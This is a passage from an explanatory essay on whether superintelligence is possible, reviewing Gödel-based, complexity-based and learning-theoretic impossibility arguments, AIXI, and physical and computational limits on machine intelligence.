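Lucas might reply that the argument needs this power in only one case, the machine that supposedly matches him. Suppose neuroscientists gave him a program that they said reproduced all his mathematical reasoning. To outdo the program, he would have to know that it was consistent, and hence that his own reasoning was. But nobody knows whether human reasoners are consistent. Good mathematicians publish faulty proofs, and the logician Gottlob Frege built a foundation for arithmetic that looked sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this sort can prove its own consistency. So if Lucas were a consistent machine, he would be unable to prove his own consistency, just as an ordinary person who wonders about the matter is.

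The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose later defended a related argument. Chalmers replied that people could build a machine using the same physics as the brain, so Penrose's argument, if correct, would rule out superintelligence only in ordinary computers.

Even a flawless version of the argument would show only that, for each computer, people can recognise some truths about its own formal system that it can't. The computer would then fail Good's strict definition, but it could still meet Bostrom's or the DeepMind one despite failing at this one peculiar task. Simon similarly argues that people might see truths that no computer can prove and yet need nothing beyond computation to get by in a complicated world.

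### Systems that nobody can model

The best-known recent argument starts from physics. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the case they made in a book of 2022, which had a second edition in 2025. They say that AGI is impossible, and not merely distant or difficult. In outline:

1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only by running an adequate mathematical model of it.
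2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
4. So no computer will ever reproduce human intelligence.

Simon uses "complex" in a technical sense, defined by seven features taken from the book. A complex system changes its parts and boundaries over time, and its parts are of different kinds that interact in different ways. Several physical forces act in it at once, energy keeps flowing in from outside, and its behavior depends on context. Tiny differences in its starting state can grow into large ones. The seventh feature is that it is non-ergodic, and the argument in the 2026 paper depends mostly on this one.

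A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at a great many cases at once. Someone who throws one die 60,000 times will get an average close to 3.5, and so will someone who throws 60,000 dice once. In symbols, for a quantity X that varies with time t,

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

The left side is the average over time in a single run, and the right side is the average over all possible runs. In a non-ergodic process, the two can differ, or the average over time may not exist. What an observer sees then depends on where the run started and what has happened since.

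Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters's work on ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which is a loss of about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds, a typical player who started with £100 has about 52 pence, while the average is about £13,150 because a few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money.

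The gamble is non-ergodic but very easy to model, because two multipliers and a fair coin describe it completely. Any laptop can simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, which in their view lack the recurrent patterns that mathematics needs. But the gamble shows that non-ergodicity does not by itself make a system impossible to model. Their argument therefore depends on the claim that human behaviour has too little regularity, which needs separate evidence.

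Their next step concerns machine learning. An engineer trains a model f by reducing its average error on n examples,

R̂ₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. What matters in practice is the expected error on the cases the model will meet once people use it. Training error is a dependable guide to that only if both sets of cases come from the same fixed distribution, so that each sort of case turns up equally often in training and in use. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never meets this condition. New situations keep arising, so a machine will always meet cases that its training data didn't cover, and low training error "provides no guarantee as to future performance". They infer that nobody can sample human behaviour adequately, and that the models an AGI would need are unobtainable.

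That conclusion doesn't follow. Without a guarantee, a model may do badly on new cases, but it may also do well. Suppose a program learns addition from sums of numbers below a thousand, and someone then asks it to add two numbers in the millions. Its training data included no such sum, so the standard theory offers no guarantee. The program will fail if it has only memorised answers, but it will get the sum right if it has learned the rule for carrying digits. Somebody has to test it to find out which it has done.

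The same reasoning would rule out learning by brains. A child learns from a finite sample of past events in the same changing world, and nobody can guarantee that what the child has learned will still work tomorrow. Inherited abilities have the same limitation, since natural selection adapted the brain only to environments that had already occurred. Yet Landgrebe and Smith think people respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. If brains manage this without a guarantee, machines might too. (The definition of AIXI, a theoretical ideal of an intelligent agent, covers even non-ergodic environments.) If brains instead have some special way of coping, Landgrebe and Smith can't say it is nonphysical, because they defend a strict form of materialism. They would have to identify it and show that no artefact could share it.

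Simon doubts that people cope as well as this suggests. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on a given street a month from now, so a traveller packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market, and people alienate their friends by accident. Humans don't cope if that means doing as well as someone with accurate models of the weather, the markets and other people. They may cope in the weaker sense of muddling through with rules of thumb, but computers can follow rules of thumb too.

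### Whether a computer could simulate a brain

A common reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that the brain is a physical system and that computers can simulate physical systems. The most ambitious version uses the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended the idea to physics, proposing that a universal computing machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Ordinary Turing machines can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he introduced the universal quantum computer, which can.

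If the principle is true, and the brain is a finite physical system, a quantum computer could simulate it to any desired precision. Quantum mechanics gives the rule by which a closed system changes over a time t,

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ),

where ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, describes the system's energy. Someone who knew H and the starting state could in principle calculate the rest.

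Landgrebe and Smith raise three objections. The first is that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem, and that modern physics, with its incomplete and idealised models, does not support it. The second is that the simulation needs H and the starting state. For a brain, that means describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information, and nobody can measure all that. The third is that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one run of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment.

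They are right that the principle is unproved, so it can't establish that AGI is possible, but its lack of proof doesn't make AGI impossible either. They are also right about particles, which is why brain emulation depends on a coarser description that captures what matters for intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith give a reason to doubt that such a description would be enough, which is that even partial dysfunction, as in intoxication, impairs the brain. This shows that the brain is sensitive to some disturbances, but not that every molecule matters.

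The last objection sets too high a standard. A real brain is also only one run of such a system and can't predict an open environment either, yet it is intelligent. Simon distinguishes emulating a particular person from emulating human-level intelligence in general. It may well be hopeless to copy someone so exactly that the copy makes every choice the original would have made, just as nobody can predict which houses a particular hurricane will hit. But forecasters can simulate a typical hurricane, and a simulated brain could similarly be a typical example of human-level intelligence without matching any particular person. Simon compares this to the drum machines of the 1980s, which could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing but were still used to make music.

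Landgrebe and Smith argue that no one could ever obtain the equations, parameters and measurements needed to simulate a complex system. They don't claim that the system's dynamics would be uncomputable if known, and they explicitly allow that simulation in principle is compatible with their view. So although they describe AGI as mathematically impossible, their argument is that it is unattainable, which leaves it possible in principle.

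Whether they have shown even that much depends on what they mean by "cannot". In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to their book, Rapaport (2023) distinguishes an "epistemic cannot" from a "logical cannot". The epistemic claim is that no known mathematical method can model a complex system, while the logical claim is that no such method could ever exist. Rapaport argues that the book asserts the logical claim but gives evidence only for the epistemic one.

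The halting problem, which Landgrebe and Smith cite as an example of mathematical impossibility, is a useful comparison. The problem is to write a program D that can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If D existed, a programmer could write a second program that ran D on its own code and then did the opposite of what D predicted, looping forever if D predicted that it would stop and stopping if D predicted that it would loop. D would be wrong about this program, so D can't exist. The proof covers every possible program, including those that nobody has thought of yet.

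Landgrebe and Smith argue from a survey of existing methods, each of which they find inadequate. They accept that mathematicians will discover new types of models, but say that a sufficient advance would have to outdo the invention of the calculus, and that leading figures have ruled out such an advance. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined the calculus either. In the published version of the reply (2024), Rapaport compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

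Rapaport also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith ask for perfect models where partial ones would do. Human drivers are far from perfect, and they don't have a complete model of the road. Landgrebe and Smith deny that their argument requires perfection. They say that mathematics cannot adequately model any complex system, even a parrot that masters a new situation on the first try. The first step of their argument, that a builder must have an adequate model of the thing to be reproduced, is also doubtful. Evolution produced parrots without modelling anything, and people built steam engines long before they had a good theory of heat. Engineers who train a neural network choose its structure and training procedure, but don't specify the abilities it acquires.

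### A proof about learning from human behaviour

The third attempt at least has the right form, since it is a theorem about every possible learning method. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thinking may be a kind of computation, but deny this means people can build a computer that thinks like a human. They say they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, and conclude that any AI systems people make in the short run are "at best decoys".

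A problem is intractable if the computation it requires grows too fast as the problem gets larger. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. The claim is therefore about whether human-level AI is attainable in any realistic amount of time, not whether logic or physics permits it.

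Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under highly idealised conditions and tries to produce human-like AI from data. Guerzhoy's critique, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), sets out the task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning. Dr. Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution 𝒟, each of which pairs a situation s with something a person did in it. She has to find an algorithm A, with a description no longer than a given length K, such that with a non-negligible probability

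Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of those appropriate in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of picking behaviours at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat it. The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are appropriate, random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n³, A needs to succeed only 1.0001 per cent of the time. If even this is intractable, real human-level AI would seem to be hopeless.

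The proof compares AI-by-Learning with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver can draw samples from a distribution of questions with yes-or-no answers, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some small, efficient program answers every question correctly, or no small program does appreciably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. Work by Shuichi Hirahara from 2022 shows that this is intractable under standard assumptions. (Those assumptions are close relatives of P ≠ NP, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.) The proof then goes roughly like this:

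1. Suppose that an efficient method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem and give its samples to M, as if the questions were situations and the answers were behaviours.
3. If a small perfect program exists, M will find a program that noticeably beats chance. If no small program beats chance, M can't find one.
4. Testing M's program on fresh samples therefore reveals which case holds, so M solves Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently.
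5. No efficient method can do that, so M doesn't exist.

This is the Ingenia theorem. Guerzhoy objects that 𝒟 changes meaning: it is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the task, but in the proof it can be any distribution that an efficient program can generate. A method that learned from human behaviour would have to work on human behaviour, but it needn't work on the samples in an arbitrary Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Step 2 would then give M data it was never supposed to handle, and the proof would fail at that step.

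If M does have to handle every such distribution, the proof can work, but then its conclusion has little to do with people. It shows that some functions are easy for a computer to calculate but can't be learned from examples by any efficient method, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that nobody can easily reverse, are the sort of function that is hard to learn. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure, and nobody has shown that it resembles their output. Someone who learns to predict chess moves, for instance, can rule out every illegal one.

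Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet". ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, which neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. The mathematics stays the same because the proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so it would show equally well that image recognition is intractable. It would also show that a computer can't learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below a certain value. Computers do learn such things, so the proof can't establish that AGI is intractable.

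A logic problem called SAT illustrates the same gap. It asks whether a formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. No known method solves every SAT problem efficiently, but whole families of them are easy, such as those in which every clause has only two terms. The difficulty of SAT in general therefore doesn't show that a particular family is hard. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that the hardest learning problems in a very broad class are intractable, but neither they nor Guerzhoy have shown whether learning from human behaviour is one of them.

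For the same reason, Dr. Ingenia's idealised conditions don't give a lower bound on the real difficulty, contrary to what van Rooij and colleagues say. Simplifying a task gives a lower bound only if none of the changes makes the task harder, and replacing human behaviour with arbitrary data may make it far harder.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij and colleagues stress that their distributions are not entirely arbitrary, because an efficient program has to be able to generate the samples. This requirement excludes some distributions but still allows a great many that look nothing like human behaviour, including ones full of strings no person would write. Another possible defence is that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so some human behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy grants that nobody could learn to predict messages that a person had encrypted with a secret random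 key. But this is hardly an interesting failure of AI, because another person couldn't predict them either. Where people follow published procedures, the data may contain the procedure itself, which would make learning much easier.

Van Rooij has also described the result more cautiously. In a talk reported by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, van Rooij presented it as showing that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard (at least as hard as SAT) "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Every practical learning method makes additional assumptions, so the qualified result is a much weaker argument for impossibility.

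*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, published a version of the objection in 2026, according to a later paper by the same critic, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026). The objection seems sound, because it identifies a specific step that fails, and the narrower reading of the theorem does not repair that step.

rit acceptance: it identifies a specific step that fails, and nothing in the narrower reading of the theorem repairs it.

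### No-free-lunch theorems

Another family of results, the no-free-lunch theorems, concerns the additional assumptions that make learning possible. Under these theorems, no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, and people sometimes cite this as proof that general intelligence can't exist.

Suppose, for example, that a learner has seen some examples and must predict the answers to two new yes-or-no questions. The answers could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. If all four are equally likely whatever the learner has seen, a learner who predicts yes-yes gets two, one, one and none right, an average of one out of two. Any other prediction has the same average. Experience doesn't help because the examples are assumed to have no bearing on the new answers.

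In the real world, the past does bear on the future, and some patterns are much more common than others. A learning method does well if its built-in preferences, called its inductive bias, suit the problems it meets. Convolutional neural networks, for example, suit photographs because they look for the same local patterns everywhere in an image. The lecture notes *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* (Grigoryan, 2026) warn against a common misreading of the theorems, which is to conclude that no better algorithm exists for a given problem because none is best for every problem.

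The no-free-lunch theorems apply to brains as well as machines. Averaged over all possible worlds, a human scientist predicts no better than chance. If that ruled out superintelligence, it would also rule out people being more intelligent than mice. A superintelligence would only have to outdo people at intellectual tasks in this world, where people already do much better than chance.

Landgrebe and Smith's guarantee is missing for the same reason. Without some assumption about how the future resembles the past, nobody can guarantee that any learner will succeed, as David Hume argued in the eighteenth century. Guerzhoy sensibly concludes that whether learning works is a contingent fact about the universe. Showing that it can't work in our universe requires evidence about our universe, which pure mathematics won't supply.

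### What a successful proof would have to show

A sound proof would need an exact definition of the ability it ruled out. Nobody has a mathematical description of human behaviour, and without one nobody can prove that a known hard problem reduces to the problem of learning that behaviour. Because superintelligence means outperforming humans at "virtually all" tasks, it would also not be enough to prove that machines must fail at one task, or at a few unusual ones.

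The proof would also have to cover every route to superintelligence. A theorem about learning from records of human behaviour doesn't apply to brain emulation or to a system that learns by trial and error, and a theorem about digital computers doesn't apply to devices that exploit other physics. Guerzhoy's 2026 paper sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they involve. A task might be uncomputable, computable but intractable, or impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data. The model might be unable to represent the solution, or the task might not be computational at all. A surprising number of the arguments concern learning from data, where the limits depend heavily on the method and the data. In 2020, for example, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals", but GPT-3 could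 do it that same year.

The existence of brains is the hardest fact for such a proof to explain. Guerzhoy argues that if physical processes can't efficiently produce creatures with human-level language, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck. The selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom describe makes the choice less clear. Still, a critic who relies on such luck has to argue for it, and also explain why people couldn't copy the result.

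A proof aimed only at superintelligence would avoid this difficulty, because nature contains no superintelligence to serve as a counterexample. It could assume that people will build machines as capable as themselves, but it would have to show that some limit in physics, computation or the tasks themselves is so little above human ability that no machine or collection of machines could far exceed people at virtually everything.

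## Theoretical limits and the room above human ability

A critic who accepts that machines could match people but denies that they could go much further has to argue that some limit lies just above human ability. Mathematics, physics and the nature of particular tasks do limit what any machine can do, and some of these limits have exact figures. Whether they rule out superintelligence depends on how far above human ability they lie.

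### A scale that runs past people

One way to find out where intelligence ends is to define a scale and look for its maximum. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define an agent's intelligence as its average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more. The Legg-Hutter score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ_(μ∈E) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here μ is an environment, a rule that determines what the agent observes and how much reward it gets after each action. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could run. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ. Σ sums over every environment in E.

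The weights fall quickly as programs get longer. An environment that takes a 10-bit program to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. Improving reward by 0.1 in the simpler environment therefore raises an agent's score about a hundred times as much as going from total failure to perfection in the other. Running a hospital would take a very long program to describe, so it hardly affects the score, and an agent could score well while being bad at most things people care about. Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could instead average over tasks of human interest, though this would lose some of the mathematical guarantees.

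The weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decision-making in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. A different weighting would change the ranking of many agents. But it is hard to think of a sensible weighting under which human memory and arithmetic would be the best possible.

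AIXI is the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, with a prior weight of 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes's rule. It then calculates the expected reward of every course of action by averaging over the weighted hypotheses, and takes the first step of the best one. No agent can score higher, because the score is this same weighted average of rewards.

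Suppose AIXI has seen the digits 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. One 12-bit program produces this pattern forever, and a 20-bit program produces it for six digits and then prints only ones. Both fit the data, but the shorter program starts with 2⁸ = 256 times the weight. If these were the only two hypotheses, AIXI would give odds of 256 to 1 that the next digit was 0. If a 1 appeared, it would immediately rule out the shorter program. AIXI also explores without special instructions, because reducing its uncertainty often leads to more reward later.

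The score applies to people as well as machines, and people clearly fall short of the maximum. They forget long patterns, make arithmetic mistakes and can't keep track of more than a few hypotheses at a time, even in environments that a short program could run. Nobody knows how far below the maximum they are, because nobody can calculate a person's score or AIXI's.

AIXI can't be built. It needs the shortest program for each environment to weight its hypotheses, and no algorithm can find that program in general, because some candidate programs run forever and no test identifies all of them. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness describe the universal intelligence score as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach it in the limit, which makes a practical test hard to construct.

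A crude approximation of AIXI would try every program up to l bits long and run each for t steps before every decision, which takes about t × 2^l steps. With l = 100, about enough to store twelve letters, there are about 10³⁰ programs, and each further ten bits multiplies the work by about a thousand. Genewein and colleagues accept that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computation for steady gains in intelligence. They also describe a more hopeful line of research that treats the training of large language models as an approximation to AIXI's predictor that improves with scale. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

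AIXI can't represent a world that contains itself, because it considers only computable environments and is not computable. It could therefore never reason that somebody might unplug it. More recent work extends the theory to agents that are part of their own environment, but practical superintelligence, if it comes, may well arrive before the theory is finished.

### What physics allows

Physical limits have the advantage that one can put numbers on them. According to Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must give off at least

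E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 K, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At Landauer's limit, that would pay for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures every second.

Estimates of how much the brain computes vary enormously. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He treated anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as plausible and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 10²¹. The number of bits a single operation erases is also uncertain, and an ordinary multiplication on a chip may erase hundreds or thousands. The table shows how many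 brains' worth of computation 20 watts could power at Landauer's limit.

| Operations per second needed to match the brain | If each erases 1 bit | If each erases 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 700 million | 700,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 7 million | 7,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 70,000 | 70 |
| 10²¹ | 7 | 0.007 |

Under most of these assumptions, physics allows a machine to compute far more than the brain does, even on the brain's own power. The combination in the bottom right corner leaves no room for improvement, but it is probably the least likely of the eight. A value below 1 there would mean that conventional digital hardware could not copy the brain's work on 20 watts. The brain could still do that work within the laws of physics, because it need not erase bits the way such hardware does.

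Real chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second on 700 watts, so on Carlsmith's central estimate it matches the brain's operations per second but uses 35 times the power. But machines aren't restricted to the brain's 20 watts, and a 200-megawatt data centre draws ten million times as much. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go below Landauer's limit.

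Bremermann's limit is a maximum speed of computation that follows from relativity and quantum mechanics. It equals c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, for each kilogram of matter, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. A device could reach this speed only by using all the energy in its mass for computing, and no design comes remotely close. The limit rules out infinite speed but hardly anything else that people have proposed.

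The speed of light, 300,000 kilometres a second, is a more practical constraint. In one cycle of a processor that runs at a billion cycles a second, light travels only 30 centimetres, so very fast thinking has to take place in a small space. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth along the surface. For a machine that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, that delay would be like an 11-minute wait for a person. A planet-sized mind would therefore probably work more like an organisation with many offices than like a single brain. Within a skull-sized space, though, light would still carry signals more than a million times as fast as the fastest nerves, which carry them at about 120 metres a second.

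Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares compare the speeds of transistors and neurons in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If it takes a thousand successive transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, a machine running at a billion operations a second could do the work of a million successive spikes a second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. At that speed, it would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes.

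Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the comparison covers only the passing on of a spike, not the calculation inside a neuron that determines whether it fires. They would be surprised if that calculation needed many more than a thousand steps in series, but they know of no scientific consensus on this. The comparison is also not an estimate of how many transistors it would take to simulate a neuron's chemistry. To keep up with a brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, all working at once, a machine would need enough hardware, fast enough memory and a way to get rid of the heat. Large AI models run on chips with clock rates above a billion cycles a second, yet they usually take milliseconds to produce a single word, because each word requires billions of operations and moving a lot of data to and from memory. The argument is also only about speed, and a mediocre mathematician with 10,000 years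 to work on a proof might still miss the idea it needs.

The comparison supports the modest conclusion that nothing in physics limits thinking to the speed of neurons. That is enough to show that the brain is not close to a physical optimum.

### Problems that no cleverness removes

Some problems have no general method of solution, even for a superintelligence. One is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. This limit is much narrower than it sounds. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a post on an online forum, points out that the theorem rules out only a program that answers correctly in every case. It does not rule out one that may answer "don't know". Such a program could, for example, run the program in question for a trillion steps and answer "yes" if it stops. If it doesn't stop, the checker could look for an obvious endless loop, answer "no"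 if it finds one, and otherwise answer "don't know". Better analysis would reduce the number of "don't know" answers but never eliminate them. Human programmers work in much the same way and leave far more cases undecided.

Other problems are solvable but may take too long. In 3-SAT, there are n on-off switches and a list of rules, each involving at most three switches. A rule might require that switch 4 be off unless switch 7 or switch 9 is on. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. The obvious method tries all 2ⁿ settings, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more switches in the same time, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

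Better ideas help far more than faster hardware here. Before October 2026, the best known algorithms took about 1.307ⁿ steps. For 100 switches that is around 4 × 10¹¹, less than a billionth of a billionth of the work of trying every combination. But the growth was still exponential, and most computer scientists suspected it always would be. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had formalized this suspicion in 1999 as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, for some fixed δ > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems relied on it.

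In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-made algorithm that refuted it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. As n grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, so no fixed δ works, but that fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Even if the constant were 1, the exponent would be about 71 per cent of n for a million switches and still 36 per cent for 10¹⁰⁰ switches.

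The real constants are much worse. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, traced them through the proof of OpenAI's sharpest bound. For problems with at most a few rules per switch, the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only when the total number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the problem too large for anyone to write down. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, made similar calculations for Anthropic's method. Even after improvements, the method's proved bound overtakes the best older algorithms on general 3-SAT only when there are about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables. Majdoddin also proved that, in a simplified model of the computation required, no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's could beat those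 older algorithms below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

The refutation therefore changed which assumptions computer scientists can make, but had very little effect on what computers can do. Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old results survive under a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which says that no algorithm gets the exponent down to n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε greater than zero. The new algorithms don't contradict that hypothesis, but they do have broader theoretical consequences. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) shows that an ordinary computer can imitate an idealised machine that always guesses right, and that the time this takes grows more slowly than exponentially. In an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expected that almost no one would see immediate consequences.

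No one knows whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check that quickly. 3-SAT is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed setting against the rules, and if 3-SAT were in P, every other problem in NP would be too. The new running time for 3-SAT still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so it doesn't put 3-SAT in P. If P equals NP and a practical algorithm shows it, a machine could quickly find almost anything it could quickly check, including reasonably short proofs of theorems. If P and NP differ, every efficient method for 3-SAT will fail on some instances.

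An unproved hypothesis about hardness can turn out to be false, as this one did, but AI has recently proved some limits too, and those don't carry that risk. OpenAI's models proved that the exponent for multiplying square matrices is exactly 9/4, according to iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report. Any arithmetic procedure for multiplying two n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is 500 million, against a trillion for the method taught in schools, so even a superintelligence could not do it with 400 million. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic also both proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It implies that the permanent, a sum of products taken from a square table of numbers, has no efficient formula built from additions and multiplications.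 Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a Czech news report, notes that this doesn't settle P versus NP, but that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

Such a proof would concern the hardest cases, and the cases people care about are often easier. According to MIT lecture notes, programs often solve SAT very efficiently in practice, though some practical instances still take exponential time. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, is just as hard in general. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003, with a length of 855,597 units. By June, other researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528.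 Proving that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of 85 years of work by one computer. A delivery firm that stopped in June would have known that its route was within a hundredth of one per cent of the shortest possible, and the later work would not have shortened it.

### Waiting for the world

A machine that thinks quickly still has to wait for things to happen. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, a mind running 10,000 times as fast as a human one would experience the wait as 50,000 years. Genewein and colleagues list weather, living organisms, economies and societies among the things that may be impossible to simulate well enough to avoid such waiting. Building things also takes time and energy, and some logically possible arrangements of matter may be impossible to construct.

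These delays mainly affect how quickly superintelligence would arrive and how quickly it could then change the world, and they are a weak argument against its possibility. Human scientists wait for the same cells to grow, so a machine could far outdo them by choosing better experiments, running more of them at once, or getting more from the results. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that laboratories had already measured. It then predicted in minutes many shapes that would have taken months of laboratory work. Any learner can extract only so much from given data. AIXI's method of prediction reaches that limit, in the sense that it makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments, and nobody has shown that people are anywhere near it.

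Chaos restricts prediction more severely. In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow roughly exponentially until they swamp the forecast. If an error e₀ doubles every d days, then after t days it is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d).

If an initial error e₀ doubles every d days, a forecast stays useful for d × log₂(e_max/e₀) days, where e_max is the largest tolerable error. For example, if forecasters measure temperature to within 0.1 degrees, errors double every two days, and a forecast is worthless once the error reaches 6.4 degrees, then the error has to grow 64-fold. That takes six doublings, so the forecast lasts 12 days. If a superintelligence measured everything 1,000 times more precisely, it would add only about ten doublings, or 20 days, because log₂(1,000) is about 10. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 20 days. In the real atmosphere the gain is probably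 even smaller, because errors at small scales, such as those in a single cloud, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems.

No amount of intelligence can improve on this logarithm. But chaos limits only detailed forecasts of systems left alone. A climatologist can say that July will be warmer than January without forecasting any particular day. An engineer can also keep an unstable system under control by measuring it constantly and correcting small errors before they grow, as the computers in some fighter aircraft do many times a second. A pilot without the computer would lose control almost at once, although the pilot and the computer are subject to the same chaos and physics.

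### Whether the limits leave extra intelligence much to do

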